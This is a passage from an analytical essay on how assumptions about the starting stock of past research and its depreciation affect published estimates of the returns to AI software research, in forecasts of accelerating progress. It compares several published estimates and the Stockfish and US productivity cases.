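That is no longer true once the growth of research changes. If the flow has been growing by 20% a year and then stays constant for ten years, the stock triples over those ten years without depreciation but only doubles with depreciation of 15% a year. The same rise in efficiency therefore gives an r about 1.55 times as high with depreciation as without it. If research growth speeds up, depreciation lowers the estimate instead. The table shows both cases over ten years. Each stock begins at the correct steady-state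 value for the growth that came before, and the r columns give the estimate as a multiple of the one without depreciation.

| Depreciation rate | Growth stops after 20% a year: doublings of stock | Relative r | Growth rises from 5% to 30% a year: doublings of stock | Relative r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.58 | 1.00 | 2.06 | 1.00 |
| 15% | 1.03 | 1.55 | 3.18 | 0.65 |
| 25% | 0.79 | 2.00 | 3.46 | 0.60 |
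| 40% | 0.58 | 2.75 | 3.69 | 0.56 |

When research depreciates faster, the stock depends more on recent work and follows the flow more closely. At an extremely high depreciation rate, the stock and the flow would grow equally fast, and the estimate of r would equal the growth-rate ratio.

Publication counts suggest that AI research sped up during the 2010s, which makes the right half of the table more relevant. If the true r is 1.5 and old research keeps all its value, a forecaster who assumed 15% depreciation would estimate r at 0.97, just below the threshold, even with a correct figure for earlier growth.

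### Does depreciation make the starting stock harmless?

Allowing for depreciation makes the error in the stock fade faster. The wrongly included or omitted research shrinks at the rate δ while the true stock grows at the rate g, so the error as a share of the true stock falls at the rate g + δ. In the example field, a stock that starts at twice its true size is still 17% too large after five years with 15% depreciation, compared with 37% without it.

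But the estimate of r depends on how much the stock grows between two dates, and the mistake in the starting value affects the first date in full. A mistake of similar size at the second date would largely cancel it, but depreciation shrinks the later mistake, so less cancels. If the assumed starting value is twice the true one, the assumed stock grows from 571 to 912 over five years, a factor of 1.6, while the true stock grows from 286 to 777, a factor of 2.7. The estimate of r is then 2.14 when the true value is 1. Without depreciation, the same twofold mistake gives an estimate of 1.61.

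| Assumed starting stock | Years compared | r with δ = 0 | r with δ = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the true value | 0 to 5 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Half the true value | 0 to 10 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Half the true value | 5 to 10 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Twice the true value | 0 to 5 | 1.61 | 2.14 |
| Twice the true value | 0 to 10 | 1.39 | 1.50 |
| Twice the true value | 5 to 10 | 1.23 | 1.15 |

A large overestimate of the starting stock can even make research appear to worsen the software. With 15% depreciation and a flow of 100, any starting stock above 667 loses more than it gains at first, so the assumed stock falls while efficiency rises.

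Depreciation does help with one kind of mistake, a wrong guess about how fast research grew before the data begin, because the guess then has less effect on the starting stock. If the forecaster assumes past growth of 10% instead of 20%, the five-year estimate of r is 1.61 without depreciation and 1.37 with 15% depreciation. If the forecaster assumes 3%, the estimates are 4.36 and 2.05, respectively.

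As long as research has grown steadily, this protection works even if old research doesn't lose value, because the true stock grows at 20% a year either way. But if research has sped up or slowed down, including depreciation as a precaution can introduce the error from the previous table. In the field whose growth rose from 5% to 30%, assuming 15% depreciation when there is none makes r 35% too low over ten years.

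Dropping the early years works better. In the example, comparing only years 5 to 10 brings the estimates closer to 1 with or without depreciation, and including depreciation then improves them. Griliches and Mairesse did much the same by leaving eight years between their starting stocks and their analysis. In the example field, with 15% depreciation, doubling the starting stock would leave the stock only 6% too large after eight years.

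OpenAI's series for training efficiency covers seven years, so an eight-year wait would use up all of it. After a shorter wait, r still depends on the starting stock. With 15% depreciation, dropping the first three years of a five-year series gives an r of 0.80 if the starting stock is halved and 1.54 if it is doubled. Dropping those years also makes the estimate more sensitive to noise. If the last measurement of efficiency is 10% too high and the starting stock is correct, r is 24% too high over the remaining two years, compared with 10% over all five.

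Research records from before the first efficiency measurement avoid this drawback, because the starting value has time to matter less before the comparison begins. In the example, with ten years of earlier records, doubling the stock's value at the start of those records makes the later five-year estimate 8.5% too high without depreciation and 2.5% too high with a 15% depreciation rate. A forecaster who has such records therefore gains little by assuming that old research loses its value.

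## What starting values do published estimates for AI software assume?

Hardly any published estimate of the returns to AI software research states a starting stock. Most assume that research had always grown at a steady rate, either by dividing one growth rate by another or by building steady growth into a statistical method. The implied starting stocks range from about 11 months to about 14 years of research at the starting pace.

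### Four fields with one growth figure each

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error), SAT solvers (which work out whether a logical formula can be true) and linear programming (which finds the best outcome under linear constraints).

For each field, they had only an average doubling time of efficiency over the whole period, and some of these averages are rough. The one for linear programming comes from a ninefold gain in 20 years. For SAT solvers, another study had found that better algorithms mattered at least as much as better hardware, so they assumed the two-year doubling time usually quoted for hardware. In reinforcement learning, efficiency refers to how much practice a program needs, not how much computation.

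They measured research by counting the people who wrote papers on each subject in OpenAlex, a database of scholarly publications. For computer vision, they included only papers labelled as both "computer vision" and "deep learning".

One growth figure can't determine r, because the Jones law has three unknown parameters and a version that allows for luck has four. Erdil and colleagues therefore used a Bayesian method. They gave each parameter a prior, which is a spread of plausible values chosen before looking at the progress made, and then put more weight on the values that made the observed growth likely. Their prior for r was extremely wide, with a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37.5. A single data point narrowed it a great deal:

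| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Median r | 90% interval | Growth-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |

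All four medians are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. Each median lies between the prior's median of 1 and the growth-rate ratio. The intervals are narrower where efficiency doubled more often. The top of the interval is three times the bottom in computer vision, where efficiency doubled about 13 times, but nearly 13 times the bottom in linear programming, where it doubled about three times.

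### The starting stock inside the prior

The method also needs a prior for how fast efficiency was growing at the first date. Erdil and colleagues chose one in which research and efficiency typically both grow exponentially, because they see that pattern in many fields. Leaving aside a correction for noise, they set the initial growth rate of efficiency to

g_A = k × (λ/β) × g_I

where g_I is the average growth rate of the number of authors over the period, and k is an unknown multiplier with a prior median of 1. The starting stock that the Jones law implies is I0^λ/(β g_A), so their choice gives

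S0 = I0^λ / (k λ g_I)

If the number of authors had always grown at the rate g_I, the weighted flow I^λ would have grown at λg_I, and the stock would be I0^λ/(λg_I). With k = 1, S0 equals this steady-state value. The prior allows for other histories, with a 50% chance that S0 is between 0.41 and 2.4 times the steady-state value and a 90% chance that it is between 1/13 and 13 times. But a single observation can't distinguish a high r from a large starting stock, so the result depends strongly on the centre of the prior.

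Erdil and colleagues warn that their choice of initial growth rate is "quite significant". If progress is much slower than that rate, their method tends to attribute some of the difference to diminishing returns, giving a low estimate of r. The estimate falls because faster initial growth implies a smaller starting stock.

Their prior for λ also pulls the estimates of r towards the growth-rate ratio, because the fitted r approaches that ratio as λ rises. The prior puts a 50% probability on λ being above 1, and the posterior medians for the four fields range from 1.26 to 2.14. Values this high are hard to believe if researchers duplicate each other's work.

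The published ratios and doubling times are enough to work out how fast the number of authors grew, and therefore what starting stock the centre of the prior implies. The next table gives that stock in years of research at the starting pace, with λ = 1. The last three columns compare the first and last dates without allowing for chance, so the middle of these reproduces the growth-rate ratio rather than the Bayesian median.

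| Field | Yearly growth in authors | Steady-state starting stock | r with half that stock | r with that stock | r with twice that stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 64% | 1.6 years | 1.31 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| Reinforcement learning | 46% | 2.2 years | 1.24 | 1.66 | 2.37 |
| SAT solvers | 8.3% | 12 years | 3.10 | 4.17 | 6.00 |
| Linear programming | 7.3% | 14 years | 1.09 | 1.51 | 2.26 |

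Halving the starting stock doesn't bring any of these values below 1. Linear programming comes closest, with a break-even starting stock of 5.6 years of research at the 1998 pace. People had been working on linear programming since the 1940s, so the true starting stock was probably larger. The Bayesian median of 1.08 is close to 1 mainly because there is little data to move it away from the prior.

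For computer vision, the break-even value is only about a month of research at the 2012 pace, so almost any starting stock would give an r above 1 if the author count and the efficiency figure are right. The lower end of the published interval, 0.82, probably reflects the allowance for luck more than uncertainty about the amount of earlier research.

The number of authors grew so quickly because the count covered only deep learning for computer vision, and few people published on that in 2012. If the number had grown by only 10% a year before 2012, the starting stock would be 10 years instead of 1.6, and r would be 2.04 instead of 1.45. Counting a broader group of vision researchers could change r more. If that group had grown steadily by 20% a year, the same progress would give an r of 4.6.

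### How 1.4 became 1.2

The estimate for computer vision matters more than those for other fields because later forecasts of AI software start from it. Eth and Davidson round it to 1.4 and use it as their main figure. They add that preliminary work inside Epoch AI suggested a value at least as high for language models.

Eth and Davidson also estimated r for algorithms in general. Across many classes of algorithm, the median improvement in efficiency on large problems was 28% a year. Between 1970 and 2014, the number of programming jobs in the United States grew about 12-fold, bachelor's degrees in computer science about 25-fold, and master's degrees about 20-fold. Eth and Davidson put the growth of research at roughly 7% a year and divided 28% by 7% to get an r of about 4. They say this estimate deserves especially little confidence.

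Dividing these rates implies a starting stock of 1/0.07, or about 14 years of work at the 1970 pace. Programming had grown quickly from almost nothing by 1970, so the true stock was probably smaller. If it was 5 years, cumulative work doubled 5.9 times by 2014 instead of 4.4, and the same progress would give an r of 3.0.

Eth and Davidson raised their estimate of r because training efficiency leaves out two kinds of progress. Techniques applied after training might double r, and new capabilities might double it again, which gave a best guess of 1 to 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers on fixed hardware would have less computing power for experiments than in the past, when hardware kept growing.

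A follow-up, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), makes these adjustments one at a time. Like the earlier paper, it defines r in terms of cumulative research, but it measures r with the growth-rate ratio, which is the number of times software has doubled for each doubling in the number of researchers.

| Adjustment | Reason | r |
|---|---|---|
| None | Training efficiency in computer vision, per doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
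| × 2 | More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| × 1.45 | Fine-tuning, prompting and other improvements after the main training | 4 |
| Cut by a quarter | Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| × 9/16 | Researchers can no longer find easy gains on ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| − 0.5 | Returns fall as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Several of these numbers are judgements. The factor of 2 is a compromise between 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. The final subtraction assumes that software can improve tenfold ten more times, that r falls by a tenth of its current value each time, and that three of these improvements will have happened by 2030.

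The factor of 9/16 replaces Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time for image recognition with OpenAI's 16 months, which was measured at a fixed level of performance. But OpenAI's series ends in 2019, while the 1.4 is based on average growth in the number of authors up to 2022. If the number of authors grew faster in the earlier years, the adjusted r is too high.

The last step reduces the r from the earlier steps by 30%, so the whole chain multiplies the first figure by about 0.86. A 10% error in the first figure therefore produces a 10% error in the final r. For the final r to exceed 1, the first figure must exceed about 1.2. The 90% interval for computer vision, 0.82 to 2.42, becomes 0.70 to 2.07, before accounting for any uncertainty about the adjustments.

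Forethought allows for that uncertainty by spreading probability evenly on a log scale from a third of the median to three times the median, or 0.4 to 3.6. This gives about a 58% chance that progress accelerates at first, which Forethought reports as roughly 60%. The next table shows how these results change with the starting stock for computer vision in 2012, using the same adjustments and threefold range.

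| Starting stock in 2012, in years at that year's pace | First figure | Final r | Chance that r is above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, compared from the end of the first year | 1.24 | 1.06 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 1.26 | 1.08 | 54% |
| 1.6 (steady past growth) | 1.40 | 1.20 | 58% |
| 3.1 | 1.57 | 1.35 | 64% |
| 10 | 1.97 | 1.69 | 74% |

The starting stock changes the odds of acceleration, but the median stays above the threshold in every row. The adjustment for computing power could have a larger effect. In Forethought's equation, researchers and computing power for experiments each account for half of the research input. If both had grown equally fast in the past, researchers would be responsible for only half of past progress, and the fourth step would cut r from 4 to 2 instead of to 3. The final value would then be 0.8 and the chance of acceleration about 40%.

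Forethought defends the smaller cut by arguing that the most useful experiments are nearly as large as the leading models. Those models have grown along with computing power, so researchers haven't been able to run more of these experiments. This is reasonable, but a cut of one quarter amounts to assuming that useful computing power grew only a third as fast as the number of researchers.

A separate version counts only improvements in running efficiency, which avoids the doubtful factor for capabilities. Converting training efficiency to running efficiency lowers the estimate from 1.4 to about 1, and techniques such as storing a model's numbers less precisely raise it to between 1 and 2. The starting stock matters more here because the estimate begins at the threshold. Halving the stock would lower an estimate of 1 to 0.9, and doubling the stock would raise it to 1.12.

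### Simulations that start from a growth rate

A simulation of the Jones law implies a starting research stock even if the forecaster never chooses one. Running the simulation requires a value for β and an initial growth rate of efficiency, g_A, which together set the starting stock at 1/(βg_A) years of effort at the starting pace. If λ is below 1, the stock is measured in years of weighted effort.

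In Forethought's simulation, β is 0.25 at the median settings, and software had been doubling every three months before AI took over the research. A three-month doubling time is a continuous growth rate of 277% a year, so the starting stock is 1/(0.25 × 2.77), or 1.4 years of weighted effort at that pace. After the takeover, progress is eight times as fast at the median settings, so the same stock equals 66 days of the new effort. This small stock helps explain why software can improve so much within a year in the simulation.

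*GATE* begins with efficiency growing by 70% a year, which makes the starting stock 1/(0.7β) years of initial spending. That is 1.4 years if β = 1, 2.9 years if β = 0.5, and 4.5 years if β = 0.32. At the model's initial spending of $5 billion a year, 4.5 years is about $22 billion if λ = 1. That stock would be correct if spending had always grown by 22% a year.

Users of *GATE* can change the returns to research by changing β. If they lower β but keep initial growth at 70%, they also assume that more research took place before the simulation began. The effects of these two changes on growth cancel at first, but not once spending rises. If spending jumps tenfold for a year and λ = 1, efficiency rises eightfold with β = 1 and 39-fold with β = 0.32, although both simulations began with the same growth rate. Data on recent progress alone can't show which value of β is right, because both simulations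 match them.

The AI Futures Model also uses the Jones law, so its settings for β and initial growth must be consistent with its assumption about past research. Setting all three independently would make the simulated pace of progress jump on the first day.

According to Forethought, Davidson's 2023 model, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, includes not only software but also research on hardware, growing investment in computing power, and a period in which AI does only part of the research. Erdil and colleagues report that Davidson estimated the returns to research by dividing growth rates. Eth and Davidson describe his hardware results in terms of cumulative research spending. Each doubling of that spending halved the price of computing power about 7 times over the long run, and about 5 times for graphics processors between 2006 and 2022.

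They add that these figures may be somewhat too high. An unsuitable starting stock could be one reason. Graphics processors were a young product in 2006. If research on them had been growing faster before that year than afterwards, assuming steady growth would overstate both the starting stock and the returns.

### When steady progress supports the shortcut

Cunningham and colleagues explicitly use the growth-rate ratio and justify it. Their research input combines human researchers, computing power for experiments, and the computing power that runs AI assistants, with each growth rate weighted by its share of spending. They assume efficiency and research effort both tripled every year, so the return to research is ln 3/ln 3, or 1. If effort had always tripled every year, the starting stock would be 1/ln 3, or 0.91 years, which means all earlier research would add up to about 11 months of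 work at the starting pace.

Their defence is that algorithmic progress has been steady, as it would be under balanced growth. If research effort also grew at a steady rate, steady progress is evidence that the starting stock was close to its steady-state value.

The evidence is stronger when research grows quickly. If λ = 1 and effort and efficiency both start by tripling every year, a true r of 2 would raise the growth rate of efficiency by half within a year, while a true r of 0.5 would lower it by 40%. If effort and efficiency both started by growing at 20% a year instead, a true r of 2 would raise the growth rate of efficiency by only 10% in the first year, which would be much harder to notice.

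But the tripling of efficiency is an average from Epoch AI's analysis of language models from 2012 to 2023, and it gives little indication of whether progress was steady from year to year. Eth and Davidson give a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months for the doubling time in that analysis. If effort tripled every year, that interval alone corresponds to an r between 0.54 and 1.5.

Cunningham and colleagues also take their staff growth from estimates for leading AI companies between 2022 and 2025, mostly after the efficiency data end. If research effort had grown more slowly before then, the stock would have grown more slowly than the recent flow. Suppose effort had grown by 64% a year, the rate for computer vision authors, and then effort and efficiency had both tripled every year for three years. The stock would have grown by only 93% a year on average over those three years, compared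 with 110% for the flow (both compounding continuously), and the true r would be 1.19 rather than 1.

Cunningham and colleagues also list other estimates of progress. With effort tripling every year, these give very different returns:

- Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency in the main stage of training improves 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest ones. The corresponding values of r are 0.37 and 0.83.
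- Parker Whitfill and colleagues estimate a 3.5-fold yearly improvement for all stages of AI development together, which gives 1.14.
- Anson Ho's estimate for all stages is tenfold a year, which gives 2.1.

Whether progress accelerates in this model depends on the return to research, how much a more capable AI system adds to research effort, and how much capability rises when algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems. They find that, with a return to research of 1, progress accelerates if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%. They roughly estimate the actual rise at 9%, based on Anthropic engineers' reports of working four times as fast, though Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high.

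With the 9% figure, the return to research (r) would have to be about 1.8 for progress to accelerate. A larger starting stock could produce that value. If effort and efficiency both tripled every year for three years, an r of 1.8 would require a starting stock equal to 4.4 years of research at the starting pace, instead of 0.91 years. To build up that stock, research would have had to grow by about 23% a year beforehand, which is between the 17% and 26% that Hajkowicz and colleagues found for AI publications in different periods.

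With a constant r, however, such a stock would also have roughly quadrupled the growth rate of efficiency over those three years. Careful yearly measurements would probably show a change that large, so Cunningham and colleagues have a reasonable case for the smaller stock if progress was steady. But they say the computing power behind models released since 2024 is uncertain, and progress in those years can't be measured well without knowing it.

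Research effort may now be growing too unevenly for the ratio to work. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. They leave this use of computing power out of their calculation because they don't know how much companies spend on it. They list measuring the returns outside balanced growth as future work.

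### The estimates side by side

The starting stocks in the table are calculated from each estimate's growth rates or settings, in years of effort at the starting pace.

| Estimate | Period of the efficiency data | Research input | r | Starting stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, computer vision | 2012–2022 | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 1.6 years, at the centre of the prior |
| Erdil and colleagues, reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | Authors of papers | 1.58 | 2.2 years, at the centre of the prior |
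| Erdil and colleagues, SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | Authors of papers | 3.54 | 12 years, at the centre of the prior |
| Erdil and colleagues, linear programming | 1998–2018 | Authors of papers | 1.08 | 14 years, at the centre of the prior |
| Davidson's 2023 model, graphics processors | 2006–2022 | Research spending | 5 | Steady-state value |
| Eth and Davidson, algorithms in general | Several decades | US programming jobs and degrees | 4 | 14 years |
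| Eth and Davidson, AI software on fixed hardware | Mainly 2012–2022 | Authors of papers | 0.5–2 | 1.6 years, from computer vision |
| Forethought | Mainly 2012–2022 | Authors of papers | 1.2 (0.4–3.6) | 1.6 years in the data, 1.4 in the simulation |
| *GATE* | None; growth starts at 70% a year | Research spending | Chosen by the user | 1/(0.7β) years, or 4.5 if β = 0.32 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Staff and computing power | 1 | 0.91 years |

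## Can the returns be estimated without choosing a starting stock?

A forecaster can avoid choosing a starting stock by fitting the Jones law directly to data on efficiency and research flow. The estimate depends on how the pace of progress has changed over time, which is rarely clear from a short series. For the chess program Stockfish, which has unusually good data, a direct fit gives r = 0.825, while the growth-rate ratio gives 2.4.

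### Fitting the law directly

The Jones law, (1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ, contains no research stock. The current level of efficiency, A, stands in for all past research, so it doesn't matter how many researcher-years it took to reach that level. Changing the units of efficiency only rescales θ.

If λ = 1, three measurements of efficiency are enough. Suppose efficiency doubles twice, and the second doubling takes k times as many researcher-years as the first. Every researcher-year adds the same amount to A^β, and the second doubling has to add 2^β times as much as the first. So k = 2^β, and

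r = 1/log₂ k

In the accelerating case of the toy model, each doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the last, which gives r = 1.71 without any count of earlier papers.

However, the estimate is very sensitive to errors. Suppose 100 researcher-years double efficiency and another 200 double it again, so that r = 1. The estimate of r falls to 0.70 if the middle measurement of efficiency is 10% too high, and rises to 1.81 if it is 10% too low.

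When λ is also unknown, the forecaster can take logarithms of the law:

ln g_A = ln θ − β ln A + λ ln I

where g_A is again the growth rate of efficiency. This is a linear regression with three unknowns. Erdil and colleagues point out that it needs growth rates from at least three periods, and that allowing for chance raises the minimum to four.

The periods must also differ in a way that lets β and λ be estimated separately. Suppose efficiency and research flow both double while efficiency keeps growing at 20% a year. Then β and λ must be equal, but they could both be 0.5 or both be 2. If efficiency then doubles again with no change in research flow, and efficiency growth falls to 14% a year, β and λ must both be 0.5.

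Even small measurement errors can bias this regression. Suppose efficiency really grows by 20% a year, and one year's figure is 2% too high. Growth over the following year then appears to be only 18%, so a 2% rise in efficiency seems to have cut growth by a tenth, which suggests that β is about 5. If research flow has also grown steadily, the estimate of λ must be similarly inflated to explain why growth hasn't collapsed, and λ/β ends up close to the growth-rate ratio, whatever the true r.

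### When growth isn't steady

A short derivation shows how much the growth-rate ratio leaves out. Let d be the yearly proportional change in efficiency's growth rate. If growth rises from 20% to 21% over a year, d is about 5%. Differentiating the equation above with respect to time gives

d = λ g_I − β g_A

where g_I is the growth rate of research flow. Cunningham and colleagues derive the same relation in a more general form before setting d to zero. Solving for β and dividing λ by the result gives

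r = λ g_A / (λ g_I − d)

If d = 0, λ cancels and r equals the growth-rate ratio. Otherwise, r also depends on λ. The table shows r for a field in which efficiency and research flow both grow by 20% a year, so the growth-rate ratio is always 1.

| Yearly change in efficiency's growth rate (d) | r if λ = 1 | r if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −10% | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| −5% | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
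| 5% | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| 10% | 2.00 | No limit (β = 0) |

The same algebra gives the starting stock. It equals I0^λ/(βg_A), and βg_A equals λg_I − d, so

S0 = I0^λ / (λ g_I − d)

With d = 0, this is the steady-state formula. In the example field, with λ = 1 and an initial flow of 100, the starting stock is 500 if d = 0 and 1,000 if d = 10%. Choosing a starting stock therefore amounts to choosing d at the first date. A direct fit still implies a starting stock, but the data determine it.

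Five years of data give only a rough estimate of d. Suppose a forecaster fits a smooth curve to six yearly measurements of efficiency, each with an independent error of about 10%. In a field growing by 20% a year, the standard error of d is about 16 percentage points. If the true d is zero and λ = 1, estimates of d within one standard error of zero give values of r from 0.55 to 5.5. With ten years of data, the standard error falls to 3.4 points and the range of r narrows to between 0.85 and 1.21.

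Faster growth helps, because the same errors are smaller relative to the progress. If efficiency tripled every year, five years of equally accurate data would give a standard error of 3 points. But efficiency figures for AI are much less accurate, and a lucky discovery can look like a change in the trend.

The assumption that d = 0 matters most when the ratio is close to 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that the efficiency of running AI has grown by 92% a year and the staff of leading AI companies by 86% (both continuously compounded), which gives an r of 1.07. The 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52 reflects uncertainty about those two rates but assumes that both were constant. With λ = 1, the central estimate would fall below 1 if the growth rate of efficiency had declined by just over 6% a year, and would rise to 1.39 if it had increased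 by 20% a year.

### Stockfish

Stockfish is a good test of direct fitting because its developers have measured its progress often. Erdil and colleagues used 255 measurements of its strength, taken over about ten years. They converted these into efficiency using figures for how much strength the program gains from extra computing time, so that about 99 Elo points count as one doubling of efficiency. They measured research flow by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the main platform for testing changes to the program, as a major Stockfish contributor had recommended.

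They then looked for the values of β and λ that made the observed progress most likely. Their model allowed for small fluctuations and for rare, large upward jumps like the one in 2020. A model with only small fluctuations could have biased the estimates.

The estimate of β is 0.476, with a standard error of 0.066, and the estimate of λ is 0.392, with a standard error of 0.079. Dividing λ by β gives an r of 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. At these values, doubling the number of tests raises the pace of progress by 31%, and each doubling of efficiency lowers it by 28%. The estimate of r is below the threshold of 1, but only by about 1.2 standard errors, so the data don't rule out a value above it.

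Over the same period, Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so the growth-rate ratio is 2.4. With the fitted exponents and these two growth rates, the formula for d gives a value between −13% and −17%, depending on whether the published rates compound yearly or continuously. The fit therefore implies that efficiency growth was slowing even though research was increasing, whereas using the ratio means assuming that efficiency growth was steady.

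The two estimates also imply different starting stocks. If both series followed smooth trends for ten years, the fitted law implies a starting stock of about 1.3 to 2.2 years of research at the initial pace, weighted for duplication. The steady-state rule gives 11 to 12 years. With λ held at 0.392, replacing the smaller stock with the larger one raises r from about 0.82 to 2.4, so the starting stock accounts for the whole difference between the two estimates.

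A starting stock of one or two years seems too small to be a literal count of decades of work on chess programs, but the same law may not have applied throughout that time. Alternatively, Fishtest may have let developers quickly find a batch of improvements that had been hard to detect before. Growth would then have slowed once that batch ran out, so the fit would overstate how fast improvements get harder, and the true r would be higher than 0.825.

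The result also depends on λ. If d stayed the same, r would exceed 1 for any λ above about 0.54. That threshold is nearly two standard errors above the fitted value, so the data are evidence against a λ that high, but not decisive evidence.

Erdil and colleagues tested whether the number of tests helps to explain progress. A model in which research has no effect (λ = 0) fitted significantly worse, with a p-value of about 0.004. They also fitted both models to the first 80% of the data and used them to predict the rest. The model with research assigned the later data about 16 times the probability that the model without it did. They chose the 80% cutoff so that the first part would include the 2020 jump, because otherwise the comparison would mostly have depended on which model predicted the jump better.

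These tests can't show that more testing caused the progress. Developers may run more tests when the program seems likely to improve, which would distort the estimate of λ. The usual remedy is to find something that affects progress only by changing research effort, but Erdil and colleagues couldn't find one.

Epoch AI gives the Stockfish estimate more weight than its estimates for four other software fields, because the data are better, and treats it as weak evidence against accelerating progress. Other forecasts use higher figures. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI, which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill calculated from average rates of progress. The Stockfish estimate is the better estimate of its kind because it uses the timing of progress as well as the average rate,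 but research on a chess program may have different returns from research on AI.

### Sixty-seven years of US productivity

A direct fit may not separate β from λ, even with a long series. Erdil and colleagues applied the method to US productivity (output relative to the labour and capital that produce it) from 1948 to 2014. They used data from Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, who approximated the number of researchers by dividing spending on intellectual property by the earnings of college-educated men.

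The best fit was β = 5.42 and λ = 1.33, with standard errors of 2.51 and 0.82. The ratio λ/β gives r = 0.245. When Erdil and colleagues repeated the fit on 100 simulated versions of the data, λ was negative in six of them, which would mean that research slows progress. Without those six, the median r was 0.251, with a standard error of 0.056. With them included, r has no finite standard error, because β can come arbitrarily close to zero.

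The exponents are uncertain because research and productivity rose together for most of the period, a problem called collinearity. Their correlation was 0.974. For estimating β and λ separately, a correlation of ρ multiplies the effective number of observations by 1 − ρ². Here that factor is about 0.05, so the 67 yearly observations are worth only about three.

Collinearity affects the ratio much less. Productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research by 5.15%, so the growth-rate ratio is 0.27. Bloom and his co-authors got about 0.32 by assuming λ = 1. All of these estimates are close, partly because the fit implies that the productivity growth rate fell by only about 0.8% of its value each year.

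The starting stock has little influence here because, as in any long series, the effort added later is much larger. On smooth trends, the fitted exponents imply a starting stock of about 9 years of weighted effort, compared with about 15 under the steady-state rule. The stock grows roughly a hundredfold over the period with either value, so switching between them changes r only from 0.245 to 0.27.

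A precisely estimated ratio doesn't prove that research caused the growth. Erdil and colleagues couldn't reject λ = 0, and concluded that the data provide only weak evidence that this measure of research influences productivity at all. The small standard error of 0.056 is therefore informative only to someone who already believes that the research mattered.

### Estimating the starting stock or giving it a range

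A forecaster could instead build a research stock and estimate S0 along with β and λ. This is the same model as the direct fit, because the Jones law turns any value of θ into a value of S0. Neither version adds information, but they can give different answers when the data are noisy, because a fit to the level of efficiency assumes that each error affects only one measurement, while a fit to growth rates treats errors as lasting gains or losses.

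Reporting r for a range of starting stocks is more useful. The next table does this for Stockfish, using smooth ten-year trends, continuous growth rates and λ = 0.392. It uses only the average growth rates and ignores the information about S0 in the timing of progress.

| Starting stock, in years of weighted effort at the initial pace | r |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.76 |
| 1.3 (direct fit) | 0.82 |
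| 2 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.49 |
| 11 (steady past growth) | 2.4 |
| 20 | 3.6 |

The break-even starting stock is 2.1 years. Readers who know the history of computer chess can judge whether the actual starting stock was more likely above or below that figure. They couldn't do this with only a single estimate of r.

A prior on S0 gives each possible starting stock a probability. The resulting range for r includes uncertainty about the past, but the choice of prior can determine the result. With the Stockfish averages, a prior spread evenly on a log scale from 1 to 20 years gives a 75% chance that r is above 1, while one spread the same way from 0.5 to 5 years gives a 37% chance. The published estimates for computer vision and three other software fields depend on their prior in a similar way.

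Erdil and colleagues recommend broad priors unless there is independent evidence for narrower ones, because a forecaster who has already seen the data may count it twice. For S0, independent evidence can come from records of earlier research, if that research contributed to the efficiency already reached when the data began.

### What experiments could measure

Controlled experiments could avoid relying on the history. Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and computing power for experiments. If all the teams start with the same software, θ and A^(−β) are the same for every team, so differences in their progress show the effect of the extra resources. For example, if teams with twice the resources make 41% more progress, λ is about 0.5. Random assignment also removes the problem that companies put more effort into projects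 that look promising.

Such an experiment would be expensive. If luck makes the progress of otherwise identical teams vary by about 50%, a company would need about 33 teams of each size to have an 80% chance of telling λ = 0.5 from λ = 1 at the usual significance level. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI systems instead of human researchers to reduce the cost. A survey would be cheaper still. It could ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. But the answers would be opinions, and few managers have seen their staff suddenly double while everything else stayed the same.

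Estimating β needs a different design, in which teams of the same size start from software at different levels of efficiency, such as the current version and one from several years ago. But researchers today already know many of the later improvements to the old version, and AI systems may have learned about them in training. The old software would then seem far easier to improve than it was at the time, which would make β look too high and r too low. One could restrict the experiment to new kinds of improvement, but it would be hard to tell whether a team had found something new.

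Knowing λ alone would still help, because it is one of the unknowns in the drift formula, but the forecaster would also need to know d to determine r. An improvement that works in experiments on small models also may not work in the largest ones, and a trial lasting a few weeks can't show how returns change over several years.

Chan and colleagues call for companies to report how they divide research spending among people, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI researchers. These figures would improve estimates of research flow, but even a few years of accurate spending data would leave d uncertain if efficiency were poorly measured.

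### Substituting labour for computing power

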